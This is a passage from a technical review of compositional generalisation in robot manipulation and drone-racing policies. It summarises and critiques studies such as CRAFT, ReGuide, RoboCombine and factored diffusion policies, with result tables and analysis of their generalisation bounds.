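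Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, began with a diagonal that gives even less information about instructions. The demonstrations showed four coloured cubes, each placed only on the plate of the same colour. After ordinary training, π0.5 succeeded in all tests of these four pairs but in only 8.4 per cent of tests of the other 12. Updating fewer of the pretrained weights raised this to 46.3 per cent, so part of the problem came from how the researchers updated the network.

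The CRAFT method keeps an image from a demonstration and changes the instruction, for example from the yellow plate to the green one. No action was recorded for this combination, but another demonstration shows how to place a cube on the green plate. The network produces two internal representations, one of the skill needed now and one of the visible situation. CRAFT combines the skill representation from the changed instruction with the situation representation from the other demonstration, and the network is trained to make the resulting action match the one recorded in that demonstration.

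The table gives success rates (in per cent) on held-out combinations. The longer task also requires pressing a button of a given colour, and its demonstrations covered only two of eight combinations.

| Policy | Cube and plate, ordinary training | Cube and plate, CRAFT | With button, ordinary training | With button, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4 | 84.2 | 0.7 | 62.6 |
| π0 | 2.8 | 64.3 | 0.3 | 40.7 |
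| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1 | 72.1 | 1.1 | 31.9 |

On a real robot, CRAFT raised π0.5's success on the held-out pairs from 9 to 43 of 60 trials. Both versions succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the demonstrated pairs.

The same-colour demonstrations cannot show whether a cube's destination depends on its colour or on the plate named in the instruction. CRAFT adds the missing information by dividing the task into skills, much as Oh and colleagues used analogies to add information about related tasks. An AI model labels the skill in each part of a demonstration. The method assumes that the steps always come in the same order and that the demonstrations contain every skill.

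Gerigk and colleagues instead make the misleading cue less useful. During training, an additional network is trained to predict the task from the image features, while the part that produces those features is trained to make this prediction harder. The instruction then becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the cue. The method improved performance on new combinations of task and visual cue, both in simulation and on real robots, and often eliminated the shortcut. Like Slaoui and colleagues' penalty, it suits only cues that should not affect the action.

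### Correcting the target of a trained policy

If a policy already knows how to handle an object but goes to the wrong place, correcting its target may be enough. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this by adjusting the two routes in π0.5 without further training. The policy starts with random numbers and changes them step by step into a sequence of movements. At each step, the method replaces the predicted change v with

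v + 5v_image − v_direct.

Here v_image is the difference the object names make through the main camera's image, and v_direct is the difference the instruction makes through the direct route. The formula strengthens the first effect and removes the second.

The method raised success from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent on one set of LIBERO tasks in which the researchers had swapped objects. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The method did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the network had trouble locating from its name. In another set of tasks, where objects were more than 30 centimetres from their training positions, the policy reached 50 per cent of the objects but completed only 13 per cent of the tasks.

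Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, present ReGuide, a method that uses a system separate from the policy to identify the named object and its position. ReGuide predicts from the policy's planned movements whether the arm is heading for something else. If so, it moves the gripper to a position and angle based on the training demonstrations, then lets the policy continue.

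Tests of ReGuide with the π0.5 policy changed one element of familiar LIBERO tasks at a time, such as the object, the destination or the scene. Some tests also used objects that the policy had never handled in training. With exact object positions from the simulator, ReGuide raised π0.5's average success rate from 39.0 to 94.5 per cent. When it estimated the positions from images, the rate was 87.5 per cent. On a real arm, ReGuide raised the number of successful trials with new pairings of familiar objects and destinations from 7 to 73 out of 80.

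Further tests suggest that the policy had kept its handling skills. In eight of the changed tasks, the researchers moved the gripper to a suitable position near the right object, then let the policy act alone. It grasped the object in 95.8 per cent of trials, compared with 64.5 per cent without this help. In another test, they kept ReGuide but replaced the policy's actions after the first handover with a simple routine that lowered and closed the gripper. Overall success fell from 94.5 to 38.1 per cent.

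ReGuide needs the positions and dimensions of objects, and statistics from the training demonstrations. It also limits the policy's movements after the handover and sometimes helps it finish. Without this assistance, success fell to 84.6 per cent. A separate module interprets the instruction, so the results show that the policy can reuse its movements in new combinations, but they do not show that it has learned to follow new instructions. Success also depends on the policy's own skill. With ReGuide, π0.5 succeeded in 49 of 50 trials with a moka pot, while OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 each succeeded in 2.

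## Robots given sequences of familiar instructions

When an instruction has several steps, the robot's policy must also work out which step applies at each moment and cope with scenes that earlier steps have changed. The policies in this section again learn from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

### Sixty-four tasks from twelve familiar values

In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four coloured buttons. There are 64 tasks, one for each combination. The policy received images from two cameras, the gripper's position and separate codes for the object, container and button. A motion planner supplied 300 demonstrations of each task. They trained the policy from scratch, except for a pretrained image encoder whose weights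 stayed fixed.

The researchers varied the number of training tasks, always including every object, container and button at least once. They then tested the policies on the remaining tasks.

| Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Success on held-out tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 56 | 23.93 |
| 16 | 48 | 82.29 |

The policy trained on four tasks had practised with all twelve values, so unfamiliar objects, containers or buttons cannot explain its failure.

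### A bound with three parts

The study's theory concerns a generalisation gap in loss instead of return. The loss measures how badly the policy predicts the demonstrated actions, and the gap is the expected loss on the test tasks minus that on the training tasks. Let p be the distribution of the training data, q that of the test data, and o, c and b the object, container and button. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then

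|gap| ≤ M · ( ‖q(o) − p(o)‖ + E‖q(c, b | o) − p(c, b | o)‖ + E‖q(z, a | o, c, b) − p(z, a | o, c, b)‖ ).

Here z is the situation the robot observes, a is the demonstrated action, and each E is an average over the training data. The symbol ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. To prove the bound, the researchers write p and q as products of three factors: the object, the container and button given the object, and the situation and action given all three. They then replace q with p one factor at a time and bound how much each replacement can change the loss. The product could also start with the container or the button.

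The first term, the marginal shift, is zero if each object is as common in training as in testing. It grows if testing uses objects that were rare or absent in training.

The second term, the instruction-compositional shift, measures how much the pairing of familiar objects with containers and buttons changes between training and testing. If training has only four tasks, in which object 0 always goes with container 0 and button 0, object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on, and testing covers all 64 possible tasks equally, this term is 1.875, close to its maximum of 2.

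The third term, the context-action shift, measures how much the situations or actions that go with the same full instruction change between training and testing. It would be positive if, say, the objects started in a different part of the table during testing. It should be zero in this experiment, because the average covers only training instructions and the same planner demonstrates every task. New combinations also produce new situations, such as reaching for button 2 when object 0 is already in container 3. Wang, Wu and colleagues discuss these situations under the third term, but the formula counts them in the second.

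The bound helps to classify causes of failure, but it is too loose to predict these results. If n training tasks include every object equally often, the second term is 2(1 − n/64). It falls only from 1.875 to 1.5 as n rises from 4 to 16, while held-out success rises from almost zero to 82 per cent. The gap can never exceed M, so the bound gives no information about its size until training includes more than half of the tasks.

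The bound is also the same for good and bad sets of 16 tasks. One bad set pairs every object with every container but always uses the button whose number matches the container's. Because the container code and the button code always match in this set, training on it can't teach a policy which of the two codes decides the button to press.

### Sixteen tasks that contain every pair

An orthogonal training set avoids this ambiguity by including every pair of values equally often. The table shows one such set, with the values numbered from 0 to 3. Each cell gives the button that goes with that object and container.

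| | Container 0 | Container 1 | Container 2 | Container 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Object 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Object 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each button appears once in every row and every column, so each pair of values occurs in exactly one of the 16 tasks. For example, the task with object 0, container 1 and button 2 is held out, but training includes object 0 with container 1, object 0 with button 2, and container 1 with button 2, each in a different task.

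A policy trained on an orthogonal set of 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2 per cent of trials on the other 48. A policy trained on all 64 tasks, with none held out, succeeded in 78.6 per cent of trials overall. The earlier figure of 82.29 per cent also came from a policy trained on 16 tasks. Its difference from 78.2 per cent may be due to chance, since success varied by about 5 points between training runs in a related experiment where the robot only had to place the object.

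The smaller, orthogonal set of tasks also gave better results than the larger set when the total number of demonstrations was low or medium, but its advantage shrank when demonstrations were plentiful. A smaller set allows more demonstrations per task. With 640 in total, for example, each of 16 tasks can have 40, while each of 64 tasks can have only 10.

Across 55 training sets, policies tended to succeed more often on held-out tasks when training had included more of those tasks' three pairs. This supports the use of orthogonal sets, but pair coverage is not always necessary. Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested a 16-task version without buttons. Any held-out task in this version is an unseen pair, yet training on about eight tasks matched the success of training on all 16.

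The number of free parameters in an additive rule may explain both results, although this comparison is not in the study. An additive rule has 7 free parameters for two factors with four values each, and 10 for three such factors. Success levelled off at about 8 training tasks with two factors and about 16 with three. Eight tasks are enough to determine an additive rule in the smaller problem if they form a connected graph, but they are too few in the larger one, where held-out success with eight tasks was only 24 per cent.

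The agreement is only rough. The saturation points are approximate, and which code matters depends on how far the robot has got through the sequence. But only one code affects the correct movement at any moment, so an additive rule could work within each stage.

### One demonstration of each task

A policy that fails on new combinations may lack the necessary movements, or it may have them and choose the wrong ones. To separate these explanations, Wang, Wu and colleagues first trained a policy on the four tasks in which the object, container and button numbers all match. Any one code in these tasks identifies the other two, so the policy can pick the right container from the button code. It did well on these four tasks but succeeded in only 0.4 per cent of trials on the other 60.

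The researchers then briefly trained the same policy on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks. Success on the 60 tasks rose to 54.7 per cent. A new policy trained on the same number of demonstrations did much worse. The first policy must therefore have learned reusable movements from the original four tasks, and mainly lacked the ability to select them from the instruction. This result resembles the one with coloured cubes and plates, where CRAFT improved recombination without demonstrations of the missing pairs.

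After this extra training, the 60 tasks were no longer held out, because the policy had seen each of them once. A stricter test used only 16 or 32 extra demonstrations. An orthogonal set of 16 tasks gave substantially better results than five sets of randomly chosen tasks. Most of the 64 tasks had no demonstration in the orthogonal set, so the policy had to generalise from the new demonstrations instead of copying them.

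The extra training lowered success on the original four tasks, and it could worsen performance on new combinations for a policy that had already learned from an orthogonal set. The researchers suggest that the policy overfitted the 64 demonstrations.

They also used human demonstrations in a different simulator, where three objects, three containers and three destinations made 27 tasks. After training on nine of these tasks, the policy succeeded in 11.67 per cent of trials on those nine and 12.96 per cent on the other 18. It did no worse on the new combinations, but this is only weak evidence of generalisation because the policy usually failed even at its training tasks.

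### Steering errors in pretrained policies

These policies had no earlier robot training. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, tested pretrained policies on new combinations of familiar steps, after fine-tuning them on 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 tasks. Every scene allowed several plausible tasks, so the policies had to use the instruction. The researchers measured steering with the language-following rate

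L = S / (S + D),

where S is the share of trials in which the policy completed the requested task and D the share in which it completed a different one. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Policy | Success, training tasks | Success, new combinations | Language following, training tasks | Language following, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 62.8 | 46.7 | 87.6 | 81.5 |
| π0 | 43.1 | 27.5 | 79.7 | 65.5 |
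| Same design as π0, no robot pretraining | 30.7 | 17.7 | 80.0 | 65.1 |

These rates imply that π0.5 completed a wrong task in about 9 per cent of trials on training tasks and 11 per cent on new combinations. The share of trials in which it completed no task rose from about 28 to 43 per cent, which accounts for most of the additional failures. But a policy that reaches for the wrong object and drops it also completes no task, so counting completed wrong tasks misses some steering errors. Some of the new combinations were also longer than the training tasks.

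Pretraining on robot data raised success on new combinations from 17.7 to 27.5 per cent but barely changed how well the robots followed language instructions. In this comparison, pretraining seems to have improved the robots' movements more than their choice of which movement to make.

### Showing the policy one instruction at a time

A system can reduce steering errors by hiding the parts of the instruction that do not apply yet. Wang, Wu and colleagues describe this as a stage-wise policy,

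π(a | z, l) = π_σ(z)(a | z, l_σ(z)),

where l is the full instruction and σ(z) identifies the current stage. The policy receives only the object code while grasping, only the container code while placing and only the button code while pressing. The corresponding bound has no separate term for new combinations of instructions. It still includes changes in the situations the robot meets, because the button-pressing stage begins after the object has gone into a container. The bound also assumes that something identifies the stage correctly.

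In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it can help to have a separate system give a policy one step at a time and judge when to move on. Their π0.5 policy succeeded in 85.0 per cent of trials with a single skill. When it received a complete instruction for 6 to 18 steps, it completed an average of only 0.93 steps before its first failure. With the separate system, it completed an average of 3.60.

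If each step had succeeded independently 85 per cent of the time, the average would have been about 4.7 steps, so supplying one step at a time removed most of the shortfall. Giving the policy recent images and the positions of the relevant objects raised the average to 7.35. With exact information from the simulator about when each step was complete, the average was 7.37, so better timing of the switches between steps would have added little.

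This approach does not always help. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Policy*, also gave π0.5 instructions one step at a time. Success rose from 1.0 to 26.0 per cent on pushing five blocks to separate targets, but fell from 40.0 to 16.3 per cent on opening a drawer, putting a cube inside and closing it. The researchers suggest that the policy may have had difficulty following the shorter instructions when each step depended on the last.

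### When one step depends on another

Some tasks require a robot to use information about a later step while carrying out an earlier one. Wang, Wu and colleagues designed a task in which the robot places two objects in different containers. The instruction names both objects but only the second object's container. The robot may put the first object in any other container.

A policy that receives only the active instruction cannot solve this task reliably because, while handling the first object, it does not know which container to avoid. In the version with 48 tasks, each of four containers is the second destination equally often, so any rule for choosing the first container will pick the second destination in a quarter of the tasks on average. A planner could solve the problem by telling the policy which container to avoid, but then the policy would no longer receive only the active instruction.

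The policy can also receive the full instruction and learn the relation from demonstrations. The researchers trained such policies on 12 of 36 tasks and varied how many of the 12 pairs of first object and second container appeared in the training set. Policies trained on more pairs succeeded more often on held-out tasks and put the first object in the forbidden container less often. Policies trained on only four pairs also grasped the correct object less often, possibly because the identities of the two objects were correlated in training.

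Performance was still weak. In one test of the two-object task, the policy succeeded in 61.88 per cent of trials on training tasks and 15.89 per cent on held-out tasks. The missing container code may partly explain this, because the demonstrations show several acceptable destinations for the same instruction. When the researchers removed the container code from the simpler 16-task version without buttons, success fell from 71 to 50 per cent, even though the policy has no relation between containers to learn in that version.

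### Starting where the previous skill stopped

Even with the right instruction at the right time, a policy may fail because an earlier step has changed the scene. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that has learned to move an empty bowl to a cabinet. If the previous skill has put a potato in the bowl, the robot faces a held-out combination of skill and scene, because it never saw a potato in the bowl while learning to move it. Changing one such detail, which should not matter for the skill, lowered the average success of four imitation methods by 34 to 67 per cent.

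Demonstrating whole sequences does not solve the problem for new ones. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took a policy that had learned single skills and trained it further on a limited number of complete sequences. It succeeded in 40.0 per cent of trials on sequences covered in training, 15.0 per cent on new sequences that partly overlapped with them and 4.4 per cent on new sequences that did not. Its average over both kinds of new sequence was 7.7 per cent.

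The researchers then built RoboCombine, a benchmark in which policies learn 50 single skills and must perform 19 new two-skill sequences, such as placing a cup on a coaster and then putting bread in a basket. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the last column, the simulator supplied the correct instruction for each step and switched to the next instruction at the right time.

| Policy | Single skills | Both steps, full instruction | Both steps, one instruction at a time |
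|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7 | 10.0 | 19.7 |
| FastWAM | 91.9 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| π0.5 | 82.7 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

If Motus had performed each step as reliably as an average single skill, it would have completed both steps in about 79 per cent of trials. Even with perfect ordering and timing, it completed both in only 19.7 per cent. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the start-state gap, the difference between the states in which a skill normally begins during training and those that a previous skill leaves behind. Whether the second skill succeeded could depend on which skill came before it.

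To reduce the gap, the researchers collected states from near the end of successful single-skill demonstrations and used them as starting points for other skills. They trained the policy from these states and its usual starting states equally often, but never on a complete sequence. They compared this targeted variation with random changes to the starting state, and with returning the robot to its usual pose between steps. The figures are again percentages, and the first-step rates are calculated from the other two columns.

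| Method | First step | Second step, if the first succeeded | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill training only | 35.0 | 7.5 | 2.63 |
| Random changes to starting states | 33.7 | 12.5 | 4.21 |
| Robot returned to its usual pose | 31.8 | 29.8 | 9.47 |
| Targeted starting states | 45.5 | 39.9 | 18.16 |

The targeted states worked much better than random changes, which can produce arrangements that never occur between one skill and the next. As in domain randomisation, variation helps most when it covers the conditions the policy will encounter.

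However, the start-state gap cannot explain every failure. The first step follows no other skill, yet without the extra training it succeeded only 35 per cent of the time, far below π0.5's success rate on single skills. The objects for the second step were presumably already on the table, which would make even the first scene unfamiliar.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested policies on a real robot using 13 sequences of two to five steps, with five trials each, and scored progress from 0 to 1. A policy trained on four complete sequences averaged 0.57 on those sequences and 0.05 on the four least similar new ones. A policy trained only on single skills, and given one instruction at a time, averaged 0.52 on the first group and 0.77 on the second. Training with targeted starting states raised average progress from 0.75 to 0.80 when the instructions switched at the right moments, which is a small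 gain given so few trials.

### Which changes to the scene matter

*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of the changed scene cause the failures. It used ten three-step sequences that its policies rarely completed. The individual skills succeeded in 79.0 per cent of trials when started from their normal states. When the skills were run in sequence, the policies completed the first step in 88.5 per cent of trials, the first two in 34.3 per cent and all three in 7.6 per cent.

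When a skill stalled, the researchers used the simulator to restore parts of the scene and let the policy continue. Without restoration, success on the full sequence was 9.8 per cent.

| Restored to the normal starting state | Success on all three steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.8 |
| Arm | 13.2 |
| Arm and drawers | 21.2 |
| Arm and objects not used in the current skill | 26.8 |
| Everything | 51.8 |

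Restoring the arm made little difference, but it helped considerably in RoboCombine. One likely reason is that Wagh and colleagues' system already returned the arm to its starting pose after each successful skill. The main remaining differences were open drawers and objects left in unusual places.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate skill that returned drawers to their normal positions. Together with some further training of the original skills and a monitor that detected stalls, this raised the success rate on all three steps from 7.6 to 26.5 per cent. When the arm returned to its starting pose and tried again without restoring the scene, the success rate was 12.9 per cent.

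Restoration works only when the change is an unwanted side effect. Closing a drawer can help a robot put a bowl on top of a cabinet, but the drawer needs to stay open if the next step is to put something inside. In one sequence where the next skill operated the drawer, restoration lowered success from 32 to 21 per cent. The potato has to stay in the bowl, so the policy needs to learn to ignore it.

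More demonstrations from changed scenes do not always improve success much. Wagh and colleagues increased their set from 581 to about 6,000, but success without restoration rose only from 11.4 to 11.7 per cent. The added demonstrations came from the same kinds of scene as the first ones, and the researchers did not test whether a wider range would have helped.

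## Drone racing with unseen pairs of track and gate size

In drone racing, the track and the gate size both affect the whole flight, whereas in a sequence of instructions usually only one factor affects the robot's movement at any moment. Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Diffusion Policies*, trained a simulated drone on some pairs of track and gate size and tested it on others. Their policies also learn from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude from a theorem in the paper that training needs to include each factor value only once.

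### Twenty feasible tasks

The eight tracks share one layout of gates but differ in the order in which the drone flies through them, with 2 to 10 gates per race. The drone passes a narrow gate if its centre comes within 0.3 metres of the gate's centre. The limit is 0.762 metres for standard gates and 1 metre for wide ones. For each task, the researchers searched for the highest speed at which an automated expert could clear every gate. The table gives these speeds in metres per second and marks the six tasks they left out of training.

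| Track | Gates | Narrow | Standard | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 2.1 | 2.4 (held out) |
| 2 | 9 | – | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7 | – | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 10 | – | 3.3 (held out) | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 (held out) |
| 6 | 3 | 2.3 (held out) | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 2 | 8.2 | 10.0 (held out) | 10.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 (held out) |

Eight tracks and three gate sizes give 24 possible tasks, but the expert could not clear narrow gates on tracks 1 to 4 at any speed, which leaves 20 tasks with 104 gates in total. Training covered 14 of these tasks, with 74 gates, and the six held-out tasks have the other 30. An additive rule, with one term for the track and one for the gate size, has ten free parameters. The 14 training pairs would determine all ten because they form a connected graph of tracks and gate sizes.

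However, the effects of track and gate size on speed are not quite additive, and their interaction matters most on the held-out task, track 6 with narrow gates. Narrowing the gates from standard size reduces speed by 1.4 m/s on track 5 and 0.9 m/s on track 8. Subtracting these amounts from the standard-gate speed on track 6 predicts 2.7 or 3.2 m/s with narrow gates, but the expert reaches only 2.3 m/s.

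### Diffusion policies and the score

The policy plans a flight as 32 points, each with a position and a speed, and a separate controller steers the drone along them. The plan comes from a diffusion model, the kind of network that generated extra training data for CompoSuite. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) introduced this way of generating robot actions and reported an average improvement of 46.9 per cent over earlier methods on 15 tasks. One advantage is that such a policy can represent several good actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a network that predicts the average of the two would steer the robot into it.

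During training, the program takes an expert plan a₀ and adds random noise ε to it:

a_σ = α a₀ + σ ε, where α² + σ² = 1.

The plan is almost intact when σ is near 0 and almost pure noise when σ is near 1. The network learns to estimate the noise, and in this study it turns pure noise into a new plan in 50 steps.

Estimating the noise is equivalent to estimating the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the plan:

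s(a | z) = ∇ₐ log p(a | z).

The score gives the direction in which a small change would make the plan more probable. If speed follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, for example, the score at a planned speed a is (m − a)/v, which is negative when a is above m. The score depends on the task z, the drone's observation and the noise level, but the formulas below omit the last two.

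### Adding the effects of two factors

Let t be the track and g the gate size. By Bayes' rule,

log p(a | t, g) = log p(a) + log p(t, g | a) − log p(t, g).

Now suppose that track and gate size are conditionally independent given the plan. Someone who has seen the plan then learns nothing more about the gate size from being told the track. In that case p(t, g | a) = p(t | a) · p(g | a). Taking the gradient with respect to a removes every term that does not depend on the plan, which gives

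s(a | t, g) = s(a) + [s(a | t) − s(a)] + [s(a | g) − s(a)].

The right-hand side is the composed score, which adds a correction for the track and a correction for the gate size to a baseline. The score s(a | t) describes plans for track t averaged over all gate sizes, and s(a | g) describes plans for gate size g averaged over all tracks.

Mitra and colleagues consider the independence plausible here because a plan's route reveals the track, while its speed and precision reveal the gate size. But conditional independence can fail even when tracks and gate sizes vary independently. Narrow gates or a winding track might make a plan slow, so if the noise obscures the route, learning the track changes what the speed implies about the gates. *Diffusion Models with Double Guidance* (2025) points out that the additive formula gives biased scores when conditional independence fails.

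The theorem limits the error when independence holds only approximately. It uses the interaction log-ratio

r(a) = log [ p(t, g | a) / ( p(t | a) · p(g | a) ) ],

which is zero under exact independence. Subtracting the composed score from the true one leaves exactly the gradient of r. If r always lies between −G and G, and its second derivative in any direction is at most M in size, then the error is at most

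2√(GM).

Suppose we move a distance d in the direction in which the ratio r rises most steeply. If the initial slope is u, the ratio rises by at least ud − Md²/2. It cannot rise by more than 2G, so u is at most 2G/d + Md/2 for every d. Choosing d = 2√(G/M) gives the bound u ≤ 2√(GM), so reducing G to a quarter halves the largest possible error.

### Hiding factors during training

The composed score requires the network to estimate scores for the track alone, the gate size alone and neither. Mitra and colleagues train one network to estimate all three by randomly hiding factors. In each training example, they have a 10 per cent chance of replacing the track's code with a "no information" code, and independently do the same for the gate size. The network therefore receives both factors in 81 per cent of examples, only the track in 9 per cent, only the gate size in 9 per cent and neither in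 1 per cent.

When the gate size is hidden, the network has to produce a plausible plan from the track alone, which discourages it from memorising a separate plan for each pair of track and gate size. This method, which the paper calls factor dropout, also determines how much the baseline and each correction contribute to a plan. Without it, many different sets of contributions could add up to the same plan.

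After this training, the network can receive both factors at once, as in ordinary task conditioning, or the program can run it three times per step and compose the results.

### Results with 14 training tasks

| Policy | Held-out gates passed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Given no factors | 3 |
| Given both factors, none hidden in training | 29 |
| Factors sometimes hidden in training, both given in flight | 29 |
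| Factors sometimes hidden in training, composed score | 26 |
| Twelve separately trained networks, composed score | 3 |
| Factors sometimes hidden in training, trained on all 20 tasks, composed score | 30 |

With this coverage, ordinary task conditioning was enough. Hiding factors did not help, and the same network passed three fewer gates when its scores were composed than when it was given both factors. Mitra and colleagues do not claim that composition improves gate passage. They attribute the difference to accumulated error. The composed score for two factors combines three network outputs, so if each has an error of up to η, the total error can reach 3η. For three factors, it can reach 5η.

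The separately trained networks were one for each track, one for each gate size and one for all training tasks together. Using their composed score, the drone passed 58 of the 74 training gates but almost none of the held-out ones. The shared network used the same formula and the same data for each single-factor score, so the two designs would have flown identically if both had learned these scores perfectly. The shared network's success must therefore come from how it extends what it learned to unfamiliar plans, which the theorem does not describe. The researchers caution that the two designs differ in weight sharing, data sharing and training difficulty all at once.

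Composing separate networks may work better for other purposes. *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) combines existing policies by taking weighted averages of their scores. The formula for factors instead subtracts the baseline, so errors in the individual networks can produce a result unlike anything they learned.

The test also requires less adaptation to gate size than its description suggests. A gate counts as passed whatever the drone's speed, and a flight that clears small gates also clears larger ones in the same places. For 17 of the 30 held-out gates, training included the same track with smaller gates, so the policy could pass them by repeating a flight it had learned. The other 13 are harder, and the composed policy passed 9 of the 10 standard gates on track 4, where training had included only wide ones, but just 1 of the 3 narrow gates on track 6. Its planned speed for those narrow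 gates averaged 3.4 m/s, only slightly slower than the 3.5 m/s it chose for standard gates and well above the expert's 2.4 m/s.

To test the independence assumption, Mitra and colleagues altered the expert's flights so that the two factors interacted more strongly. The difference between the network's score for both factors and its composed score grew steadily with the interaction, as the theory predicts. Composed flights passed 87 per cent of held-out gates without the added interaction and 37 per cent at its strongest. Giving the network both factors at once still worked as well as before, so the 14 tasks evidently contained enough information for it to extend the added interaction to new pairs.

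Computing this difference for a new task requires neither a flight nor a demonstration. Its average size was 0.45 on training tasks and 1.08 on held-out tasks. It is a rough warning at best, because it also includes the network's own errors. Relative to the effect of gate size, it was larger for track 4 with standard gates, where the drone passed 9 of 10 gates, than for track 8 with wide gates, where it passed 1 of 2.

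### Results with each track seen once

Hiding factors helped when training had only eight tasks, chosen so that every track and every gate size appeared at least once. The other 12 tasks have 58 gates in total. Across several training sets and runs, the network passed 2 to 9 of these gates with ordinary conditioning, and 21 to 29 (36 to 50 per cent) when factors were sometimes hidden during training.

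Eight tasks are too few to determine an additive rule, which needs at least ten. Each of the eight tracks appears with exactly one gate size, so the training pairs form three separate groups, one per gate size. As with the diagonal of the four-by-four grid, these pairs would not determine a single held-out task even if the effects of track and gate size were perfectly additive. The paper does not include this count and claims that such a training set suffices.

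The network passed up to half of the gates, probably by keeping to the right route and adjusting little to the gate size. Hiding the gate size during training teaches the network to choose a route from the track's code alone, so an unfamiliar pairing is less likely to send it along the wrong route. On tracks 1 to 4, which account for 34 of the 58 held-out gates, the expert's speeds for standard and wide gates differ by at most 0.4 m/s, so ignoring the gate size makes little difference there. The results do not separate this explanation from a real ability to combine the effects of track and gate size. A test could do so by counting only tasks with smaller gates than the network had seen on that track.

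With the expert's speed as a third factor and similarly sparse coverage, hiding factors raised success on held-out combinations from 5–11 per cent to 25–32 per cent. The improvement again came from the training, and at sparse coverage composing the scores did worse than giving the same network all the factors.

### Why the theorem does not justify sparse training sets

The bound of 2√(GM) is mathematically correct, but it does not show that covering every value once is enough. Mitra and colleagues assume that training tasks come from independent draws of each factor. If every track and gate size has a positive probability, so does every pair, as in the robot hand's simulator. A training set that leaves some pairs out therefore does not follow the assumed distribution, even if it was produced by chance.

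A held-out pair has probability zero under the distribution of the actual training data, so its interaction log-ratio contains the logarithm of zero. No finite G exists, and the theorem gives no useful bound. The paper does not address this problem, which is more than a technicality. We could instead apply the theorem to an ideal distribution that includes all pairs, but its single-factor scores would then be averages that include the held-out tasks, and a network trained without those tasks learns different averages.

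In the earlier wrist-height example, suppose the heights for the plate are 10 cm with the long arm and 14 cm with the short arm, and those for the mug are 16 cm and 20 cm. When the noise is high, the score points towards the average action, so composing scores amounts to adding and subtracting averages. With all four cases in the data, the average is 18 cm for the mug, 17 cm for the short arm and 15 cm overall. The composed answer for the mug and the short arm is 18 + 17 − 15 = 20 cm, which is correct. If that case is missing from training, the averages become 16, 14 and 13.3 cm, and the composed answer is 16.7 cm. The three remaining cases are enough to determine an additive rule, but composing averages does not recover it.

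In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) measured this problem in diffusion models that generate coloured digits. The table shows the percentage of images with the requested digit and colour. The last row covers only pairs absent from training.

| Pairs in training | Both factors given | Composed score |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally often | 99.98 | 98.15 |
| All, unequally often | 99.98 | 86.10 |
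| Only some | 33.14 | 7.40 |

In the second row, no pair was missing and giving the model both factors worked almost perfectly, but composition became less reliable because digit and colour were correlated in the training data.

Gaudi and colleagues then added a penalty during training on

‖s(a | t, g) − s(a | t) − s(a | g) + s(a)‖²,

with digit and colour in place of t and g. Like Oh and colleagues' objective for analogous tasks, it pushes the network towards an additive rule instead of hoping that one emerges. The penalty raised the composed result in the last row from 7.40 to 52.38 per cent. It was less effective on photographs of faces. Asked for smiling men, a combination it had never seen, the model succeeded in only about 9 per cent of attempts.

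Mitra and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the drone can stray from a reference flight. They trace how an error in the score leads to an error in the plan through the noise-removal steps, and then to an error in position through the controller. To guarantee that the drone passes through a gate, the limit must be smaller than the gate's half-width, which is 1 metre at most. The limits they calculated for the 20 tasks ranged from 2.46 to 17 metres, so none gave that guarantee. They use the limit only as a diagnostic.

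### Do randomisation and conditioning reach only 10 per cent?

Mitra and colleagues write that the network given no factors represents domain randomisation and task-conditioned reinforcement learning in their experiments. Since it passed only 10 per cent of held-out gates, they conclude that randomisation or generic conditioning alone does not lead to generalisation across held-out combinations in their benchmark.

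The 10 per cent result came from a network with no task descriptor, so it does not measure task conditioning. Without information about which of eight tracks to fly, the network passed only 16 of the 74 gates it had trained on. The conditioned network in the same study passed 29 of 30 held-out gates after training on 14 tasks, but only 3 to 16 per cent after training on eight. The pessimistic conclusion is therefore about right for sparse training coverage but wrong for dense coverage.

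Two studies of drone racing provide more direct evidence about domain randomisation in reinforcement learning, which the figure does not measure. In this setting, a policy usually trains on far more variation and can receive useful information about its surroundings. Both studies use reinforcement learning and give the policy the relative positions of the next two gates. These positions are more useful than a track number because they let the policy treat a new track as a series of situations similar to those on familiar tracks.

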